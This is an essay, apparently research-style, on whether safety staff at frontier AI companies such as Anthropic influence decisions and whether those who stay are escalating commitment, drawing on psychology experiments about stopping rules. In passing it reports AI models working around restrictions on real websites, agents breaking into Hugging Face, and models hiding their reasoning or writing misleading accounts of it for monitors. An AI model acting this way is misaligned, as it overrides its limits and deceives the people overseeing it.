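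Some of this work also makes money. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, makes models better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic noted that people in AI safety argue about whether developing the technique was "really" safety research, and concluded that it was. The 80,000 Hours guide adds that the technique has arguably sped up the field, leaving less time to reduce other risks. A company would pay for research like this even if nobody on its staff worried about catastrophe. Funding for research that can only delay a product or embarrass the company is better evidence that safety staff influence how resources are used.

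The case for doing research inside a company has grown stronger in one respect, because outsiders who can study only public models are working on weaker systems than the ones that worry people most. Anthropic and OpenAI now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills, and an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

But joining a company is no longer the only way to study its models closely. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident as an outside organization and published a detailed report. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If other companies do the same, a safety researcher could get some of the benefits of working at a frontier company without depending on it for her salary.

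Safety staff have access to the models, but Mills reports that researchers have not yet found a technical way to control the most advanced ones. Sources said that some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The problem may just be very hard, so the failure to solve it doesn't show that safety staff lacked resources.

### Decisions that cost money

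80,000 Hours recommends judging a company by actions that require sacrifice rather than by statements from the company or its employees. It says that managers and staff are mostly honest about their work, but that companies select people who believe in the company's decisions.

Anthropic took one such action early in its history, when it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public systems had narrowed. The company presumably lost some customers by waiting, although it had a much smaller business to protect then than now.

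A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic later abandoned this kind of restraint. According to the post, the company's leaders repeatedly gave early staff and investors the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. However, its 2023 statement had warned that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier", so the releases are more consistent with the written record than with the reported impressions. People who joined because of those impressions still had reason to feel misled, while those who joined after Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024 could see that the company was releasing frontier models.

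Anthropic's pause pledge was meant to govern a far more expensive decision, whether to keep developing more capable models. In 2023 the company planned to commit, in terms outsiders could understand and check, to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy put that plan into practice. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge, citing its competitors.

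The change is strong evidence that Anthropic would not promise to pause alone. Whether it also shows that safety staff lacked influence depends on what they wanted. They may have argued for keeping the pledge and lost. But some of them may have argued for dropping the pledge because they thought keeping it would hand the lead to a less careful company, in which case the decision would be an example of their influence.

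Anthropic's actions in autumn 2026 suggest the opposite. In its October report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

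The suspension makes it harder for Anthropic to test how its models behave online, but it doesn't take a product off the market. A company whose model had interfered with government websites would also have legal reasons to act, whatever its safety staff thought. The suspension is therefore better evidence that people inside the company look for and report such problems than that they can stop something profitable.

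Other steps required a larger sacrifice. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Six days after Mills's story appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. That is a weaker statement because it doesn't commit OpenAI to any delay.

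A pause in releases gives up revenue, so it is the best evidence that safety concerns can change an expensive decision at Anthropic. The pause doesn't settle the dispute inside the company, because some employees want Anthropic to stop training new models, and the spokesperson had acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### Moving other companies

If a careful company can set standards for its rivals, its staff can reduce risk well beyond their employer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the usual example. 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced the frameworks OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted afterwards, and the similarity and timing make that plausible. But the British government was also pressing leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar anyway.

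The same guide points out that commercial pressure also pushes companies to behave alike. This can make them more cautious or less. Anthropic's framework may have made its rivals more cautious in 2023, and the rivals' progress gave Anthropic a reason to drop its pledge in 2026.

The largest collective action by staff came on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers, who later numbered 1,171, warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition stopped any one company from slowing down by itself.

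The statement's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. Some coverage, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstated this as a call to slow AI down. The signers did not ask their employers to do anything, although John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily.

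Less than seven weeks later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The employees may have contributed to this, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Amodei argues that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can act |
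| July | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | AI company staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face incident |
| Early September | An Anthropic employee resigns in protest |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agree |

There is some evidence for that interpretation. Amodei's essay links to the employees' statement and uses its language about "pacing the frontier". But Amodei had signed the statement, as had Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and two of OpenAI's most senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, so this was not simply junior staff pressuring their bosses. One signer also commented that prominent AI leaders, including the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported the ability to slow down.

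Amodei gave two other reasons for the call: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. The first entry in the table cites his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which came out before the employees' statement. Events could have led the staff and the chief executives separately to say much the same thing at about the same time.

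Even if the statement persuaded the chief executives, a company gives up much less by supporting a coordinated slowdown than by slowing down alone. Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only one, access for outside evaluators. The other two need agreement between companies and between governments. Amodei also stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

One way to judge this is to compare Anthropic's conduct with its 2023 statement. The company wrote that if AI safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, its role would be to sound the alarm, which could mean directing collective effort towards safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. It also said that it should act as if safety might be that hard until it had enough evidence to rule this out. By September 2026 its chief executive had sounded an alarm but had not proposed a halt. A safety researcher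 who joined because of the statement could fairly say that the company had done part of what it described.

Another, more plausible effect of the employees' statement is that colleagues who share the same doubts may be less likely to mislead one another by keeping quiet, because more than a thousand names are on a public list. Schulman hoped the statement would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

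### Why the record is ambiguous

Measuring the influence of safety staff at a company such as Anthropic would require comparing what the company did with what it would have done without them, which nobody can observe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would delay 30 of every 100 risky releases even without its safety staff, and that the staff cause another 10 delays and never prevent one. Someone who credits the staff with every delay will be wrong about 30 of the 40 delays. It would also be wrong to conclude from an on-time release that the staff have no influence, because they cause 10 delays in every 100 risky releases.

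A comparison of two companies, identical except that only one had safety staff, would need about 350 risky releases at each for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Real companies decide on far fewer risky releases, and they also differ in other ways. Leaders who worry about AI probably hire more safety staff and make more careful decisions, so a careful company with many safety staff might have been just as careful without them.

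Some influence also leaves no record. A product manager may drop a dangerous idea before writing it down because she knows the safety team would object. But a company may also announce a delay as a safety measure when the product wasn't ready anyway.

A group's influence is also different from the influence of each person in it. If 1,171 employees did help to change Amodei's mind, the statement would probably have worked just as well with 1,170. If the researcher had turned down her job in 2024, Anthropic would probably have hired someone else, so her own influence is only the difference between what she has achieved and what that person would have achieved. 80,000 Hours thinks this difference is usually too hard to model, although it expects the person who gets the offer to do the job better than the next candidate would have.

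A safety researcher has better evidence of her influence than outsiders do. She may have seen a launch plan before and after her team objected, or heard a manager say which argument changed the decision. If the date moved by a month, she can ask whether engineers had already wanted more time. But she can't easily find out how many other plans changed, or failed to change, in meetings she didn't attend.

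## Are safety staff who stay escalating?

A few safety staff who stay may be escalating, but the effects found in experiments are too small to explain why most stay. The researcher at Anthropic works under several, but not all, of the conditions that make people persist. Published accounts by staff of joining, staying and leaving also help answer the question, because they record what the staff expected and which evidence they considered. They don't reveal motives, so nobody could tell from a blog post whether any of the people named here are escalating.

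### How the job compares with the experiments

| Condition | Result in experiments | At a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | People invest slightly more in a plan they chose | Usually present, since many staff could work elsewhere |
| Public advocacy | Observers reward persistence, but an audience hardly changes behaviour | Present for staff who recruit friends or write in public |
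| Time already spent | Having spent some time matters, and the amount may not | Present within the first year |
| Ambiguous evidence | People who chose a plan rate reports about it more kindly | Present nearly all the time |
| A goal that seems near | People want to finish | Present for anyone who expects superintelligence soon |
| Repeated bad news | Reinvestment fades | Present, but mixed with good news |
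| One person decides | True of nearly every experiment | Absent |
| Clear figures show the failure | True of Staw's exercise and its successors | Absent |

Plan C, as Alexander (2026) calls it in *Against SURA*, shows how a goal can seem near for years. Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously get ahead of their rivals and stay there. At the last possible moment, they pause together and "burn the lead", spending whatever months they have on alignment research with models close to superintelligence. Alexander regards this as a dangerous backup in case the world can't agree on a global pause.

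An employee who accepts Plan C doesn't expect her company to slow down until the end, so she won't count its rapid progress as negative feedback. She also can't find out whether it will stop until there is little time left to do anything else. But she can check some of the plan's assumptions now. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is on course for a lead of less than a month. If she thinks the alignment research would take six months, she already has reason to think the plan will fail.

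Sharing the decision with many people could make escalation either less or more likely. Staw's students controlled all of the $20 million, whereas if the researcher resigns, Anthropic keeps its strategy and probably fills her job. She may feel little need to defend decisions that executives made. But she can also tell herself that joining was right and that management let her down, and so admit every setback without asking whether she should still be there.

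By a rough calculation, about 2.6% of those who stay might do so because they chose the job. Suppose each employee's inclination to stay is a score on a bell curve, and everyone above a certain score stays. If 90% would stay for another year anyway, a responsibility effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the rough average from the Polish and American replications, raises that by 2.4 points, to 92.4%.

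| Would stay anyway | Share of stayers due to an effect of 0.15 | Share of stayers due to an effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 11% | 28% |

The last column uses the average sunk-cost effect in imagined choices, though the effect is often absent in real ones. The bias could matter for a substantial minority of the staff in the bottom row, for whom bad news has made the decision a close call. Applying results from imaginary budgets to jobs is a guess, and some of the people the bias keeps in their jobs would be right to stay. Still, the bias would have to be much larger than anyone has measured to account for most of the people who remain.

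### People who joined knowing the objections

When reading what staff write, it helps to ask whether they named a condition for leaving, whether their standard for influence has changed, and whether they gave weight to evidence against their choice.

Carlsmith did the most on the last of these, before he started work. In his post, he asked whether Anthropic does more harm than good, whether it employs too much of the AI safety community's talent, and whether working there would distort his views or imply that he endorsed the company. He concluded that Anthropic was probably good for the world, but was less sure than he would have liked. He also put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more.

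He said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job prevented him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted to do, which is a condition he could check. He also said he would admit the mistake and go if he decided that joining had been wrong, but he did not specify what would lead him to decide that. He thought his most likely reason for leaving would be that he could do better work elsewhere, which is the comparison the economic rule requires.

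Anthropic dropped its pause pledge three months after Carlsmith started there. He had already written that he was wary of any case for the company that relied on it making very costly commercial sacrifices, so by his published expectations this was only mildly bad news, and his staying is poor evidence of escalation. But someone who expects few sacrifices is hard to disappoint, so an outsider may learn little from his lack of disappointment.

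Carlsmith also planned to keep in touch with people who held other views on AI, but declined to promise that he would learn nothing that brought him closer to his new colleagues. He foresaw a problem that no statement can solve: if his views do move towards theirs, it may be because he learned something from them or because he absorbed their views through daily contact.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls that he was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI when he told one of Anthropic's co-founders that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks that was when he decided to join Anthropic.

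He wrote this from memory about four years later. If he remembers correctly, he set aside an objection because someone he had just met assured him that the company had influence. That conversation would have given him no way to tell later whether he had been wrong. Many people probably take jobs this way, so a researcher checking whether staff have changed their standard for judging an employer may often find that they never set one.

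### People who stayed through a setback

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote a personal post defending the policy that replaced the pause pledge. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he had pushed for the change and was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Because he had not chosen the old policy for Anthropic, the responsibility effect gives him little reason to defend it.

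A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. He now says a strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. Giving up a position he had publicly supported is the opposite of escalation, at least on the policy itself. But someone can abandon a policy to protect a larger commitment, such as the belief that Anthropic must stay at the frontier.

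In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky asks readers to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that changing a policy is either bad or fine. This is sensible for most policies but works less well for a commitment, which is useful because it binds people even when they later think they should break it. If staff rate evidence for their company's strategy too favourably, they will also do so when judging the merits of a change.

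According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for the change was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because doing so could require expensive safeguards or even a pause. That flaw is real, but people could have seen it in 2023. An organization that gives weight to a foreseeable objection only once a commitment becomes hard to keep may be rationalizing, but it may also have learned from experience how strong the incentive was.

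Whether someone has moved the standard depends on what they said beforehand. Another critic on LessWrong recalls that, in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The critic makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent over time. If two employees now say that everyone knew the pledge could change, the one who once invited outsiders to hold the company to it has moved the standard, but the one who always called it provisional has not.

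Karnofsky also gives the clearest condition for stopping, in an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post. Speaking for himself, he said that if he ran an AI company, he would want no part in building a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of being malign. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, given how governments and rival companies were likely to respond. The cases that staff have actually faced, such as models that work around restrictions or hide their reasoning, probably count as unclear, so his condition leaves them to judgement.

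After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with parts of his warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Marks as writing that more senior employees are more concerned and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

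Marks reports that the most senior staff are the most worried, which suggests that years of investment have not made them play down the danger. But people can admit that AI is dangerous without admitting that the frontier-presence premise is failing. Someone who accepts the premise thinks careful people are needed at the frontier because AI is dangerous, so greater fear may strengthen their reason to stay. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence is more relevant, because it concerns whether the strategy is working.

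### People who left

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, about two weeks before the company announced the end of the pledge. In his resignation letter, included in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there. He listed research on why models flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that went into production, and one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He also wrote that the organization constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

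Sharma's letter does not name a condition he had set for leaving, so failing to name one does not distinguish people who stay from people who leave. The achievements the letter lists could equally be reasons to stay. Sharma had described the pressures in more detail in internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them, so outsiders lack the most useful evidence.

Coxon's case does not fit the standard account of escalation well. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He left because he expected pressure to race would eventually lead the company to cut corners, and because models were becoming harder to monitor. A colleague who stayed on the same evidence would have disagreed with him about a forecast, and no past disappointment could settle that disagreement.

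*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is the most direct account of bias from someone who left. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter, partly because Zarkesh doubted that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh writes of working there, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning".

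The letter describes a change in the whole company's standard. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh also credits the company with sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh thus weighs evidence on both sides, as Carlsmith did before joining.

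Zarkesh became more convinced after leaving, during hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. One explanation is that distance made old biases visible. Another is that people tend to think better of a choice just after making it, as in the studies of graduates who had accepted jobs, and quitting is also a choice. Someone who resigns with a public letter also has a position to defend. Mills reports that Coxon's resignation post has had more than 115 million views, so returning to the industry would be far more awkward for him than leaving would be for the researcher.

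Some safety staff leave a company without losing faith in frontier presence. VKTR's *A World in Peril* reports that Dylan Scandinaro left safety work at Anthropic in February 2026 to become head of preparedness at OpenAI. A study that treated every resignation as a loss of that faith would misclassify him, because he still works on AI risk inside a frontier company.

### Other reasons for staying

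Preference, the best-supported explanation of the responsibility effect, may also explain much of the loyalty at AI companies. If people stay because they always liked the strategy, a 2024 recruit and someone who joined in March 2026, knowing the pledge was gone, should judge the company similarly if they held similar views before joining. If committing to the company distorts judgement, the 2024 recruit should judge it more favourably. Comparing them requires a record of what each thought before joining, such as an application essay or an old blog post.

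If safety staff stay for their shares, departures should bunch just after vesting dates and rise when staff can first sell freely. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their first shares vest. Nolan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to go public, which will give researchers a chance to check for this pattern. If staff stay to justify their own choice, departures shouldn't jump at those times, because selling shares doesn't change who chose the job. Someone who stays for the money could also make bleak, accurate forecasts.

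Even staff who plan to give their shares away can have a strong financial reason to stay. An employee who commented on Carlsmith's post said that relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on donations of up to half their equity, while later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Suppose two people each have $400,000 in unvested shares:

- Early employee: $200,000 donated + $600,000 matched = $800,000 for charity
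- Later employee: $100,000 donated + $100,000 matched = $200,000 for charity

The early employee has four times as much charitable money at stake and has probably worked there longer. If a study found long-serving staff more reluctant to leave, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the money for the effect of the years already spent there.

Staff disagree about how much equity affects their judgement. Another Anthropic employee wrote in the comments that equity accounted for only a tiny fraction of the pressure they felt, and that friends and a secure, high-status job mattered more. A reader replied that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it isn't there. Carlsmith accepted his equity for now, but acknowledged that favouring safety could cost him money and said he might give up the equity later. Both he and the employee were judging their own susceptibility to bias,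 which people do badly.

An employee who updates her beliefs well will sometimes find the company better than she expected and sometimes worse, and these surprises should roughly cancel out over time. If good and bad surprises are equally likely, similar in size and independent, the chance that at least eight out of ten are bad is 56/1,024, or about 5%. An employee with that record was probably too optimistic at the start and has not corrected for it since. Escalation would produce this kind of record, but so would believing a recruiter's exaggerated promises and being slow to learn otherwise.

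The people who remain may also look more convinced because some doubters have quit or been dismissed. Suppose a company hires 50 believers and 50 doubters, and each year 5% of the believers and 25% of the doubters leave. After three years 43 believers and 21 doubters remain, which raises the believers' share from 50% to 67% without anyone changing their mind. With annual departures of 2% and 10%, it would rise only to 56%. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, so the second case fits it better. Who applies and who is hired probably affects the share of believers there more than who quits.

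### The same questions for outside critics

Campaigners against the AI companies also chose their strategy freely, defend it in public, have spent years on it and get ambiguous feedback. The negative part is that the companies are still racing and the world has not agreed to stop them.

An insider and a campaigner can each treat any event as support for their own side. When Anthropic drops a pledge, the insider sees proof that competition is fierce and careful people are needed inside, and if Anthropic keeps one, the insider credits the safety staff. The campaigner sees a dropped pledge as proof that companies can't restrain themselves and credits outside pressure for a kept one. But an event can't support a belief if the opposite event would have supported it just as well. Either of them could avoid this mistake by saying beforehand which event would count against their own side.

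Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, came close to proposing such a test. He wrote that he had never believed in Anthropic's scaling policy, and in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he asked others to update and "not always be surprised in the same direction". That is a fair test of calibration. A reader then asked where Yudkowsky had said in advance that the policy was empty. This question is also fair, because a cynic can't claim credit for a forecast he never wrote down.

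Yudkowsky also asked people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and to ignore promises and early signs of hope. Promises are easy to make, so there is a case for discounting them. However, without a date for judging the outcome, he never has to count anything good a company does as evidence against his cynicism. Anthropic's pause in releasing new models is a sacrifice it has already made, and a critic who would have counted a refusal to pause against the company should count the pause in its favour.

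Critics differ on this as much as employees do. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but first gives six arguments for it, including that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, says he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build dangerous technology more safely than one's rivals would. He argues that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the circumstances. No company could meet that standard if it were taken literally, but his article also describes what meeting it might look like, which readers can compare with what Anthropic does.

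Alexander complains that people who want companies to stop unilaterally have no plan for what happens if the race continues without those companies. He invented the label he uses for these opponents, and they might not recognise themselves in his description. Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for a race, but then ChatGPT alarmed the public and made a pause more likely. Given this history, staff hired before 2023 should be able to explain how the change affected the case for their jobs, and campaigners who switched to seeking a pause should be able to say what would make them switch back.

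### Studies that could settle it

One useful study would ask safety staff how likely certain events are by a given date, such as the company delaying a release by at least a month on a safety team's advice, or adopting a particular proposal. If staff give such events an average chance of 60% and only 40% of them happen, they are overestimating their own influence, or at least their teams', by 20 percentage points.

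To find out whether choosing the job causes the error, researchers would have to compare people who chose the company with people who arrived when it bought their employer, and ask both groups how much they liked its strategy before they joined. Staw's theory predicts that the gap between the groups will widen after bad news.

The main obstacle to testing this is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, a study would need about 700 people in each group, more in total than signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Measuring the same people before and after an event would reduce this to about 250 in each group, if their two answers had a correlation of 0.8. Even then, several companies would have to take part and let staff answer in confidence.

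Another study could ask people hired just before and just after the pledge ended to rate the same documents about it. People who cared about the pledge would have been less likely to join after it ended, so the later recruits should be more relaxed about the change. If the earlier recruits were more relaxed instead, escalation would explain the result better than selection, though researchers would also have to allow for what the earlier recruits had learned on the job.

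Zarkesh suggests looking for a more specific bias, one against competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by arguing that it can't trust its competitors to lead, which gives its staff a reason to think badly of them. Coxon similarly described a mood of sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. Staff might therefore judge their own company accurately and still misjudge whether it needs to race.

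An experiment could test whether having chosen an employer biases staff in its favour. Staff would read about an invented safety measure, such as publishing confidential figures on how fast a company's models are improving. Half of them, chosen at random, would be told that Anthropic had proposed it, and the rest that OpenAI had. If Anthropic's staff rated the measure as more sincere when it was attributed to Anthropic, and the difference was smaller among people who had joined through an acquisition, that would suggest a bias linked to having chosen the company. Campaigners could rate the same measure, attributed to either an AI company or a government agency.

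## What helps people change course?

The most promising way to help people stop in time is a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which they will leave or stop investing. In experiments with senior executives, these rules helped when they were set for the executives but did little when the executives wrote their own. Plans to stop and think after bad news also have some support. The evidence for other remedies is weaker, and one well-known idea, judging people on how they decide instead of on results, failed a close replication.

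All these remedies aim at de-escalation, which means reducing or ending investment in a failing course of action. A remedy could achieve this just by making people more cautious about everything, but then they would also underfund projects that deserve more money. An experiment can rule this out only if it includes projects that are going well, and many experiments include only failing ones.

### Limits set in advance

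Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies in *Deescalation Strategies*. In one of the three most effective, people wrote down minimum targets and agreed to change the policy if it missed them. Outlining the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding did not seem to help, according to Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. Someone who wants to continue can fill such a list with advantages, but would find it harder to explain away a missed target.

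*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports experiments in which executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with new products that had failed. Better information did not reduce the bias much, and neither did committing at launch to a rule they had written themselves. Committing to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better still. No remedy removed the bias completely.

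The two studies disagree about rules that people write for themselves. The study of executives is closer to professional work, so it is safer to assume that self-written rules do little. People may set a standard so low that they always meet it, or decide afterwards that a near miss counts as a success. Nobody is going to give the safety researcher at Anthropic a rule for when to resign, so her closest option is to ask someone outside the company to draft one.

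Pala and colleagues also report that managers in Boulding's experiments kept escalating if they believed they could control the uncertainties. An employee who thinks one more year of hard work will win over her managers is in a similar position. A rule based on what the company does may suit her better than one based on how hopeful she feels.

Rules can also change what people report. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied a bank that tried to curb its lenders' commitment to troubled borrowers through closer monitoring and changes of decision-maker. This had some benefits, but it gave lenders a reason to avoid rating a borrower as risky, because a bad rating would trigger closer monitoring. Anthropic's old scaling policy created a similar incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. An employee whose rule is to leave if she has no influence will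 likewise be tempted to count a manager's polite reply as influence.

### Plans to stop and think

An if-then plan ties a situation to a response, such as "if I get bad news, I will review my decision". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues have found that people are more likely to act on an intention when they put it in this form. The plan seems to make the situation easier to notice and the response more automatic.

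*Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) describes a 2007 experiment by Henderson and colleagues that compared two plans. Participants answered knowledge questions using a strategy they had chosen. Some planned to switch strategies if they got disappointing feedback, and others planned to think about how their strategy had been going. The researchers then gave participants made-up scores.

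People who had planned to switch did so after a poor overall score, even if their recent answers had been improving, while those who had planned to review the evidence switched only if their recent answers had been getting worse. So planning a review can help people quit without making them ignore signs of recovery.

In a 2015 experiment by Wieber and colleagues, groups played city councillors who were paying for a new kindergarten. Groups that planned to judge the project as neutral observers, with no responsibility for earlier decisions, escalated less. An AI safety researcher could try the same thing by asking whether she would advise a stranger with her skills and options to take her job.

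Doerflinger and colleagues tested a plan that told people when to deliberate but not what to think about. In their first experiment, 83 participants did a German version of Staw's exercise, and half of them wrote out the plan three times: "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!"

If the plan works as intended, it should reduce investment after bad results and make little difference after good ones. People with the plan invested 0.37 standard deviations less overall, though this could have been chance (*p* = 0.098), and there was no sign that the effect depended on the results (*p* = 0.573). People who had the plan and got bad results invested significantly less than the other three groups combined, but that could also happen if the plan made people more cautious whatever their results. Doerflinger and colleagues advise caution about this experiment.

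Their other two experiments used a version of poker with small cash prizes. Players could see both hands but not the shared cards, so the researchers could calculate the exact chance of losing at each decision. In the second experiment, 63 students planned either to deliberate or to decide quickly when things looked bad. Those who planned to deliberate were less inclined to stick with a losing hand, but this could be because deliberating helped or because rushing hurt. The third experiment added a group with no plan, and its results also favoured deliberation.

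The evidence is encouraging, but most of it comes from one network of researchers, and participants used their plans within minutes of making them. An employee might have to remember her plan for a year. She could tie it to an event she is unlikely to miss, such as the company dropping a written safety commitment.

### Letting someone else decide

Staw and Jerry Ross recommended replacing managers partway through a project or having different people make the first and later decisions. The results for Boulding's executives support this, as does the finding that California banks recognized more bad loans after senior managers left. However, FORRT records the results of *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) as mixed. The first of the paper's two experiments found no evidence that the effect was stable over time.

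Dunegan and colleagues asked 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience, to imagine running one of its divisions. The division had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 of it, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 would give a 20% chance of earning back the full $100,000. The average loss would be $80,000 if they continued and $60,000 if they stopped.

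Half of the participants read that they had authorized the original spending, and half read that a predecessor had. Some then read that whoever authorized it had shown good judgement, and others read that that person had shown poor judgement. Participants also stated the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the remaining money.

| Who authorized the spending | Feedback on the decision | Continued | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
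|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 | 29% |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 | 49% |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 | 41% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 | 40% |

Changing the decision-maker hardly affected how many people continued the project overall (50% of those responsible for it and 45% of those who had inherited it), but it did affect how well they judged the risk. Spending $40,000 for a chance of recovering $100,000 breaks even when that chance is 40%. On average, people who had inherited the project required almost exactly that chance, whatever the feedback. People responsible for it accepted a lower chance if they had been praised and required a slightly higher one if they had been criticized.

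A new person may therefore help mainly by being less sensitive to praise and blame. Individual answers varied widely, though, and many people who inherited the project still took a bad bet. The wording of the choice also changed with the feedback. People who had been praised could "save" the remaining $40,000, while those who had been criticized could "accept a loss" of $60,000, so either the feedback or the wording might explain the result. Schultze and colleagues cite this experiment as finding no effect of framing, but framing did affect people responsible for the spending, in the opposite direction to what prospect theory predicts.

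Dunegan and colleagues concluded that firms might do better to keep the original manager and describe disappointing results bluntly. That would reduce escalation but, judging by their figures, could make managers slightly too quick to stop. Replacing the manager instead disrupts the project, and Gunia and colleagues found that a successor who identifies with the previous manager may defend that person's decision.

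The researcher can't let someone else decide whether she resigns, as a firm can when it reassigns a project. She can ask for advice from someone who did not choose her job, but none of these experiments tested whether advice works as well as a change of decision-maker. A campaigner against AI companies would be a poor choice, as would the friend who followed her to Anthropic, since he has a similar decision of his own to defend.

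### Affirming values and looking for gains

Simonson and Staw found that making failure less threatening helped people change course. Self-affirmation experiments by Sivanathan and colleagues suggest how to make failure less threatening and how the attempt can go wrong.

In the second experiment, students who had answered ten questions about their most important value gave their failing division $8.6 million of the next $20 million. Those who had answered questions about their least important value gave it $12.6 million. A third group, who had inherited the failing division and answered no questions about values, gave it $10.2 million.

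In the third experiment, students had hired an imaginary trader who then performed badly. Students praised for creativity were 0.56 standard deviations less committed to the trader than students who got no praise. Praise for decision-making backfired, leaving students 0.65 standard deviations more committed than those who got no praise.

The engineers' results fit that pattern, because those who read that their judgement had been good were the most likely to continue. Simonson and Staw's success with reducing the threat is compatible with this, since telling someone that a bad result won't count against her is different from telling her that she decided well. Every participant in Sivanathan and colleagues' experiments saw a failing choice, so the experiments don't rule out that affirmation also makes people quit good projects.

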